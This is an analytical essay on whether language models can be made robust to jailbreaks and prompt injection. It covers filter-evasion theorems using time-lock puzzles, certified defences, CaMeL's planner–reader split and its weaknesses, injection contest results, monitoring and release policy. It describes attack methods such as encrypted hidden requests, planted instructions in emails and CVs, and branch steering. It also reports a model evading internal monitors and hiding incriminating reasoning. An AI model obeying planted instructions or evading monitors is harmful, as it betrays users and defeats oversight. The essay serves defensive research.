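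For example, if p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 55. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker calculates that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 4 × 10 = 40. The maker then needs only 2^24, which also leaves 16 when divided by 55. The saving is trivial here, but if t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion steps and the maker only a few thousand.

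The attack then works in three stages:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A text generator normally makes random choices between likely next words. The attacker uses the digits to make those choices, which produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

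A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't detect that there is a request at all.

The main weakness of the result is that it applies only if somebody builds a model that behaves like this. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. A milder version of the problem already exists, since stronger Claude models can decode some ciphers that weaker ones can't. A small classifier might therefore miss an enciphered request that a larger model can decode.

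The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards inside the model. The constructed model has to decrypt the request before acting on it, so a probe of its internal activity might detect the decrypted request. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't provide safety by themselves. This conclusion is a good argument for using probes as well.

A second theorem covers output filters, which might still catch the answer. It describes outputs whose harm no efficient filter can detect, even one that runs for longer than the model. The harm is hidden in a puzzle that takes so long to solve that the user couldn't realistically solve it either. The theorem could apply to a business plan with terrible consequences that nobody can foresee, but it fits weapons instructions poorly, because the attacker has to be able to read them.

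### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

Ball and colleagues rely on a problem being hard to solve, and in October 2026 AI models refuted a famous hypothesis about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and held that any algorithm for this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and OpenAI published another.

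The refutation doesn't affect the filter theorem, because the construction for prompt filters doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It assumes that no one can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the factors of n.

Translating the puzzle into 3-SAT and using the new algorithm would be slower than existing methods. Encoding t squarings as conditions takes more than t variables, so the algorithm would need vastly more than the t steps of solving the puzzle directly. Factoring n through 3-SAT would be no better, because the running time of the best factoring methods grows much more slowly than that of the new algorithm.

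Other hard problems are unaffected for similar reasons. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the OpenAI algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that its fastest version tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

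A large quantum computer would be a more serious threat because it could factor n. Ball and colleagues cite newer time-lock puzzles based on Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. Their detailed proof uses the older puzzle, though they discuss extending the proof to other puzzles.

### What theory from image classification adds

Research on image classifiers suggests that robustness might also be hard to achieve because images contain so many numbers. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If random noise raises or lowers every value by ε, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √3,072 × ε, or 55ε. An attacker can choose the changes so that they all push the total the same way, which moves it by 3,072ε.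 The attack therefore moves the total about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size, and this factor grows with the number of pixels.

Geometry gives a more general version of this argument. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in a million points on the surface lie more than a tenth of the radius from that region. If pictures were spread evenly over such a sphere and a classifier got half of them wrong, nearly every picture would be close to a mistake. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues used this kind of geometry to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in some classification problems. But real photographs aren't spread evenly, and people have no trouble recognising a cat after an attacker has changed each pixel slightly.

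Robust classifiers may also need more training data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points. With suitable settings, one labelled example was enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grew roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Robustness is still possible with more data, and researchers have since improved it by training on millions of artificially generated pictures.

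The third argument is that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one strong clue gives the right label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues each lean slightly towards it, by 0.03 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.06 makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak clues, so it is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved a result of this type in 2018. It shows that a trade-off can exist, but whether there is one for real pictures depends on what clues they contain.

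Robustness has improved slowly. In 2017, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues got 46% of small colour photographs right under attack, and by 2024 the best published result on the same collection was about 74%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 99% right without an attack. Rando and colleagues add that researchers still don't fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

These theorems cover only small changes to an input, so they don't transfer neatly to jailbreaks.

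### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed. Certificates and attacks approach the worst case from opposite sides, as Schwinn and colleagues explain:

damage from the best known attack ≤ true worst case ≤ limit proved by the certificate

If the certified lower bound on a model's robustness were close to the upper bound found by attacks, an evaluator would know almost exactly how robust the model was. In practice, the gap is large even for image classifiers. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, and Schwinn and colleagues expect certificates to be even harder to obtain for language models because the models are large and text is complex.

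Randomised smoothing is one of the few certified methods that work on large image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A small change to the picture can alter the vote only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture overlap heavily. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and a share p of the votes for the winning label, the label can't change unless the attacker moves the picture further than

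R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. That sounds generous until one spreads it over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 brightness values. It then allows the attacker to change each one by less than a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The vote share is also an estimate from thousands of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability and classification becomes much slower.

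For text, a filter can hide random tokens instead of adding noise. Suppose it reads a prompt of 100 tokens many times, each time with a different 90 hidden, and takes a majority vote on whether the prompt is harmful. If an attacker replaces three tokens, about 73% of the readings will include none of the three, so no more than about 27% of the votes can change. The verdict is therefore certain to stand if at least 78% of the votes agreed before the attack.

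If an attacker replaces six tokens, the filter needs about 98% of the votes to certify its verdict. With seven, more than half of the readings could change, so no certificate is possible. The filter therefore has to judge requests from a tenth of their words to guarantee protection against six replacements, while the best-known gradient attack adds 20 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 to defend against attacks that add tokens to a prompt. The defence erases tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would catch, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, so the defence is certain to block the prompt.

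The cost depends on where the added tokens might be. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 added, the number of versions to check is as follows:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10^20 |

Each check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless request. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will wrongly block a harmless request about 19% of the time. Errors on such similar texts are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower.

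The guarantee holds only for harmful requests that the filter already recognises, with extra tokens added around them. If someone rewrites the request as a story, translates it or encodes it, the prompt no longer contains the original wording for the filter to detect. Partly for this reason, Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations.

### Attacks that exist and attacks that someone can afford

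The undecidability results prove only that an attack exists, not that anyone can find it easily, and they give no lower limit on how often a filter fails in practice. This common objection to impossibility theorems applies less to the other theorems. Wolf and colleagues also prove that, with one further condition, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the harmful component will work, and their experiments found such prompts by sampling from a fine-tuned copy. The attack by Ball and colleagues is designed to be easy to produce, but it works only against a model that can decode it. In both cases, it is uncertain whether real models meet the assumptions.

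Cryptography shows that a system can be secure even though a successful attack certainly exists. Anyone who guesses the key to a message encrypted with a 128-bit key can read it. But there are 2^128 possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years. Adding one bit to the key doubles this time and adds almost no work for the defender. A language model could likewise be secure despite having jailbreaks if finding one were anywhere near as hard.

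Critics can reply that nobody has shown language models to be comparably hard to break. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system would require solving a specific problem that has resisted attack for decades. No such proof exists for jailbreaks, and without a formal definition of harm it is hard to see how one would begin. Breaking language models has also taken far less effort, with experts finding universal jailbreaks in leading systems within hours. In the small classifiers that Howe and colleagues tested, doubling the computation used for defence less than doubled the computation an attack needed.

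Finding a jailbreak is also probably easier than guessing a key. With a good cipher, an attacker learns nothing about the right key from a wrong one, even if the two differ by a single digit. But a failed jailbreak may produce a partial answer or a hesitant refusal, which the attacker can use to decide what to try next. Providers can reduce this feedback, but they can't remove it without making the product less useful. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, cryptographic hardness even helps the attacker, by hiding the request from the filter.

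Cryptography's own security is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it rests on unproven hardness assumptions. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, including one that NIST was evaluating for protection against quantum computers. The article argues that AI may eventually show every relevant algorithm to be breakable, though it acknowledges that this is much harder than breaking one. Even so, widely used ciphers have withstood decades of public attack by people who knew exactly how they worked, whereas the safeguards on today's leading models are months old and mostly secret.

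The theorems therefore don't rule out a model that takes more resources to jailbreak than the jailbreak is worth to an attacker. For now, a developer can support that claim only by measuring the resources that known attacks require, and a new technique could require fewer even if the model stays the same.

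## Can a system be safe if its model can be fooled?

Developers can also assume that attackers will fool the model, and build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do much harm. This works best for agents that read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. These agents do harm through their actions, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and ordinary software can block an action without understanding the text that led to it.

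### Why prompt injection is hard to fix in the model

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old database flaw, because instructions and outside text reach a language model together. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text a visitor types into a web form, so the database can't interpret any of that text as a command.

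The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model still processes everything the same way, by predicting the next token. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

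OpenAI took a similar view that month when discussing the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences rely on current language models. The evidence so far supports their doubt, since Nasr and colleagues broke both specially trained models and separate filters.

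None of this proves the problem is unsolvable. Without a built-in boundary there is no guarantee against failures, but training could still make them very rare. David C advises working out what a successful injection could do, and considering not using a language model if that risk is unacceptable.

### Limiting what planted text can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. David C passes on a simpler version from an online discussion, in which a model's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open the user's files, because the stranger can't.

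The easiest way to apply this is to ask the user before each risky action, as Atlas does before purchases and emails. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and an agent that keeps asking saves its user less work.

A stricter method reduces how much information passes from the untrusted text to the rest of the system. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The agent then emails the files marked "yes". An attacker who plants instructions in a file can at most get that file wrongly marked as an invoice, which is much the same as what they could achieve by submitting a fake invoice.

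### CaMeL, step by step

Few tasks reduce to yes-or-no answers. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, handles a wider range of tasks. It combines two language models with an interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a plan. One model writes the plan without seeing any untrusted text, while the other reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools.

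Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget file to Bob, at the address in his latest email. That email actually comes from an attacker using Bob's name. It gives the attacker's address, and a hidden line tells the assistant to send the user's tax return there as well. An ordinary agent would read the whole email and might send both files. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds Bob's latest email, extracts the address, opens the budget file and sends it to that address.
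2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model extracts the attacker's address. The hidden line may fool this model, but it has no way to send anything, and the program has no step that opens the tax return.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, and only the user and Bob's real address have access to the budget file.
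5. Before sending the file, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action. This policy lets a private file go only to people who already have access to it. The attacker's address isn't among them, so the interpreter refuses.

The tax return is safe because the plan was complete before any model read the email. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. The budget file needs further protection because the plan already includes sending it, so the attacker only has to change the destination. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL adds the labels and policies for this reason. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as examples of what these labels and policies can block.

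### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where a coordinating agent passes parts of each task to specialised agents. The 112 tasks were about managing industrial equipment, and none included an attack. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

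Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected in a file, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if the plan already provides for it. In some tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

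The researchers measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (from 36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may just have been too weak. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on its design than on these rates.

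These tests also ran without any policies, so they measured only the protection that keeps the tax return safe in the example. Adding policies would block more attacks but could also stop some legitimate tasks, and how many would depend on the developer's rules.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program covering every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program was fallback steps that the agent never used. Even with these detailed plans, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The plans improved the performance of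 some small open models by up to 19%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes, but not whether the information it uses is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't make the assistant email anyone else, but they can change the contents of the message. If the user asks for a summary of a contract, an attacker who wrote part of the contract may be able to falsify the summary in the same way.

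Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan tells the agent to close cookie banners, so it clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website without departing from the approved plan. A policy is little help here because "click at this point on the screen" could mean almost anything, unlike "send this file to this address". The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the screen showed, but they also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both checks.

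The guarantee also depends on where untrusted text enters the system. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in text from a malicious website, that text reaches the planning model. A similar problem arises when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three agents, all using CaMeL, to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent included the database text in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

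Every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way. The researchers stopped all of them by having agents send instructions and outside data to each other through separate channels, much as parameterised queries do. The change also reduced the share of industrial tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average.

Someone also has to write the policies, and the software has to enforce them correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can lose a label when untrusted data affects a value only indirectly, by determining which branch of the code runs. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each action separately, so it can't naturally enforce a rule about the whole task, such as that an agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Their extension checks the entire plan against such rules before the first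 action and, if it finds a violation, requests a new plan from the planning model.

### How agents fare without such designs

Most evidence about current agents comes from tests in which the model itself has to resist the attack. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks planted in text the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. These averages suggest that agents were much easier to attack through what they read, though they can't be shares of all attempts, because only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded overall.

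*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that tested only planted text. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

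Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when researchers tried them on the other models. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

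Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single planted text, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know as much. But the rates are averages over attempts by people of very different skill, so a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

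System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show large improvements during 2026. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6's card from February reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

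In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 has since done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* puts attackers' success rate against it on that benchmark at 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three.

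OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. At the new rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The test used OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and Astra was trained by the same approach. An outside attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, as Yin and colleagues' small trained attacker did on a related model, GPT-6 Luna.

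At these failure rates, an agent may be safe enough to summarise newsletters, but perhaps not to make bank transfers unsupervised. Dziemian and colleagues call for better training and for designs that isolate untrusted text, as CaMeL does. The two complement each other, because better training would make the model that reads the untrusted text harder to trick into returning a false address or summary.

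### When the harm is the answer itself

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it can't stop a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Other designs can help if the user's aim is to trigger an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to manipulate it into offering a huge discount. The system can turn the request into a database search, delete the customer's message, and have the model write its reply from the search results alone, so the model never sees the manipulation while writing the quote.

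This doesn't work when someone wants instructions for making a nerve agent. Showing the answer is the harmful action, and the system can't decide whether to block it without judging what the text means. That requires a classifier, which attackers can also fool. A developer could limit the chatbot to a fixed list of approved answers, but then it would no longer be a general-purpose assistant.

How much a provider can do to prevent hacking depends on where the code runs. If the agent works on the provider's computers, the provider can restrict which networks it reaches. If the user copies code the model wrote and runs it elsewhere, the provider controls only the model's text. For jailbreaks, developers therefore also try to limit who can use the model, how long an attacker can keep using it, and how long each technique keeps working.

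### Vetted access

With vetted access, the developer judges the customer as well as the request. This helps in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos 5 through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI varies the safeguards by user within a single model. It trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

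Someone without access to Mythos 5 can't jailbreak it, however skilled they are. But Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so an attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards may not need Mythos. Vetting can also miss a dishonest employee at a trusted company or an attacker with a stolen password. Even without a password, an attacker could hijack a trusted customer's agent by planting text in a web page. OpenAI's stricter refusals apply only after something has raised suspicion, so they may miss an attacker using a new account with no history.

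### Account monitoring

Monitoring can reveal mosaic prompts, which look harmless one at a time, but only if the provider keeps records. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. An attacker who spreads questions over many months would be harder to detect. The monitor must also recognise the disguised requests as harmful, and a disguise that fooled the classifiers may fool it too.

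Monitoring can also catch people who are still developing an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine a prompt injection. This won't expose attackers who practise on their own copy of the agent. Users are also unlikely to notice the finished attack, since successful attacks in the contest left few clues in the agent's reply. Detailed logs of the agent's actions and reasoning contain more evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to check effectively.

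A second model can read the logs, and OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It designed this system to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but a hijacked agent may show some of the same signs. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, and an attacker might plant text containing the same instruction.

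### Fast patching

OpenAI's work on Atlas shows how a company can find and fix attacks before criminals use them. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections and test each draft on a simulated copy of the browser agent. The attacking model could read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and use it to improve the next draft. In one attack it found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

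Patching depends on someone finding the attack, and a patch may block only one version of it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned. Rerunning known attacks is sensible, but it can't reveal new techniques.

A fast patch helps more when the harm grows with each use of the attack. If a planted web page steals data from 1,000 people a day, fixing the weakness after one day instead of 30 spares 29,000 people. A jailbreak that produces a complete set of weapons instructions may do its damage the first time it works, and a later patch can't undo that. A patch is more likely to hinder someone who needs the model's help over several months, because it could force them to find a new jailbreak before they can finish.

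## Must a model be robust before it is released?

A company that can't make its model resist every attack still has to decide whether to release it. Some argue that a model with dangerous capabilities shouldn't be released until it is hard for attackers to misuse. Critics reply that this standard is too strict, or that it tests the wrong thing.

### The argument for waiting

Suppose a new model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Its refusals in ordinary use are weak evidence that it is safe, because the few people who want a weapon will search for a prompt that works. A trial release probably wouldn't expose the problem either. If one user in 100,000 wants a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no such user. The company would then see no attempts to get this help, and couldn't tell whether its safeguards worked.

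Release is also hard to undo. Nobody can recall published weights. A company can switch off a hosted model, but it can't take back an answer that someone has already copied. The argument for requiring robustness before release is therefore strongest for open weights. It is weaker for a hosted model when the misuse takes months, because the provider has time to notice and close the account.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Adam Gleave and Euan McLean, 2023) argues that robustness matters even without a human attacker, because developers use some models to train and supervise others. A reward model, for example, scores the answers of a model in training, and the training favours whatever scores well. In effect, the training searches for answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates one bad answer in a million, random sampling would almost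 never find it, but training could drift towards it. Similarly, if training penalises only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches, the model can drift towards misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The paper gives the example of a superhuman Go program that lost to opponents trained to exploit it.

Developers can reply that they limit how far they optimize a model against a reward model, update the reward model during training, and keep some monitors out of training. The argument also supports making reward models and monitors robust, which is different from withholding a chatbot until users can't jailbreak it. It matters for release when a company relies on a monitor to make release safe. OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but OpenAI says they can't replace good alignment.

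### How bad must the harm be?

Delaying a model's release because someone can talk it into insults would do more harm than good. Most supporters of a robustness requirement would accept this, so the dispute is about how severe the potential harm must be to justify a delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

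OpenAI uses a much lower threshold for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It isn't obvious how to count incidents when the harm is spread across many people. A prompt injection that steals $200 from each of ten million users costs $2 billion, but it could count as one incident or ten million. A rule limited to severe harms may therefore fail to cover the attacks that ordinary users are most likely to suffer.

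### Capability gain compared with what?

A jailbreak that produces only what a search engine would find does no extra harm, so critics want any requirement to depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do. Developers broadly agree, but they measure that gain against older tools. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools of 2023. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

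Comparing new models with an old baseline keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by half a percentage point over the model before it. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten models the chance has risen by five points.

An old baseline can prevent the release of a model that adds nothing to what anyone can get today. It seems best to use the old baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, and today's tools to estimate how much harm a particular model's safeguards will prevent. OpenAI's framework allows both, since its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models.

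### When a rival is easier to break

A made-up example shows how much those other models matter. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a new model if it had no safeguards. Of these, 400 would spend at least $60 to get past safeguards, 100 would spend at least $300, and 10 would spend at least $14,000. (These amounts are close to FAR.AI's costs for breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its lower bound for the two models it couldn't break.) Suppose also that anyone who gets the new model's help has a 3% chance of carrying out an attack, that nobody succeeds without AI, and that everyone uses the most capable model they can afford to break.

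The table gives the expected number of attacks. In the last two columns, a rival model is also available and costs $60 to break. The weaker rival gives its users a 1% chance of success.

| Cost of breaking the new model | No rival | Equally capable rival | Weaker rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $300 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| $14,000 | 0.3 | 12 | 4.2 |

If there is no rival model, better safeguards that raise an attacker's cost from $300 to $14,000 prevent 2.7 attacks. If there is an equally capable rival, they prevent none, because the 400 people who would pay $60 use the rival instead. Honest users would still face any extra false positives. If the rival is weaker, the safeguards still prevent 1.8 attacks by keeping 90 people from the more capable model.

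The example supports a common robustness rule at least as much as it supports giving up on one. If every comparable model cost $14,000 to break, the expected number of attacks would be 0.3 in all three columns. But no rule can affect capable open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The example also assumes that each attacker pays separately. If one of the ten big spenders posts the jailbreak online, the cost of an attack falls to almost nothing for everyone until the provider fixes the vulnerability.

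OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. With the equally capable rival in the table, OpenAI could let the cost fall from $14,000 to $300 and meet all of these conditions. With the weaker rival, the same change would add 1.8 expected attacks, so OpenAI shouldn't make it. The company would have to judge how its own model compares with its rival's, and it has a commercial interest in finding them equally capable.

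### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to phishing victims, and making the model more robust doesn't supply that information. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences where the context is visible, such as in email systems that scan for malicious links.

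The objection is convincing for phishing, because a filter can check every message regardless of who or what wrote it. It is less convincing for weapons, where there are fewer later chances to intervene and missing one could be catastrophic. A provider also has information that the bare model lacks, such as who holds the account and what else they have asked. The objection is therefore stronger against testing a model in isolation than against testing a whole product, including its access rules.

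Requiring robustness is also difficult in practice because a requirement needs a test. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, wrote in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that measuring how well safeguards resist new attacks was still an active research area. It made no claim about which combination of safeguards works best. A regulator could still set a minimum, as FAR.AI does with its Minimal Standard, and fail any model that known attacks break easily.

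### What developers require of themselves

All twelve policies that METR compared describe deployment safeguards, but only nine include conditions under which the developer would halt a release.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability, the lower of two danger levels. Robustness is only one way to meet this requirement. For each plausible route to severe harm, the company can argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI could release a model that is easy to jailbreak if it gave access only to customers it had vetted.

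Evidence for robustness can include how successful red-teamers are with a given amount of resources and how often jailbreaks turn up in real use. To assess its monitoring, the company can measure how quickly it patches a newly discovered jailbreak and how easily red-teamers create new accounts without detection.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The leadership appoints the group's members and can also act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

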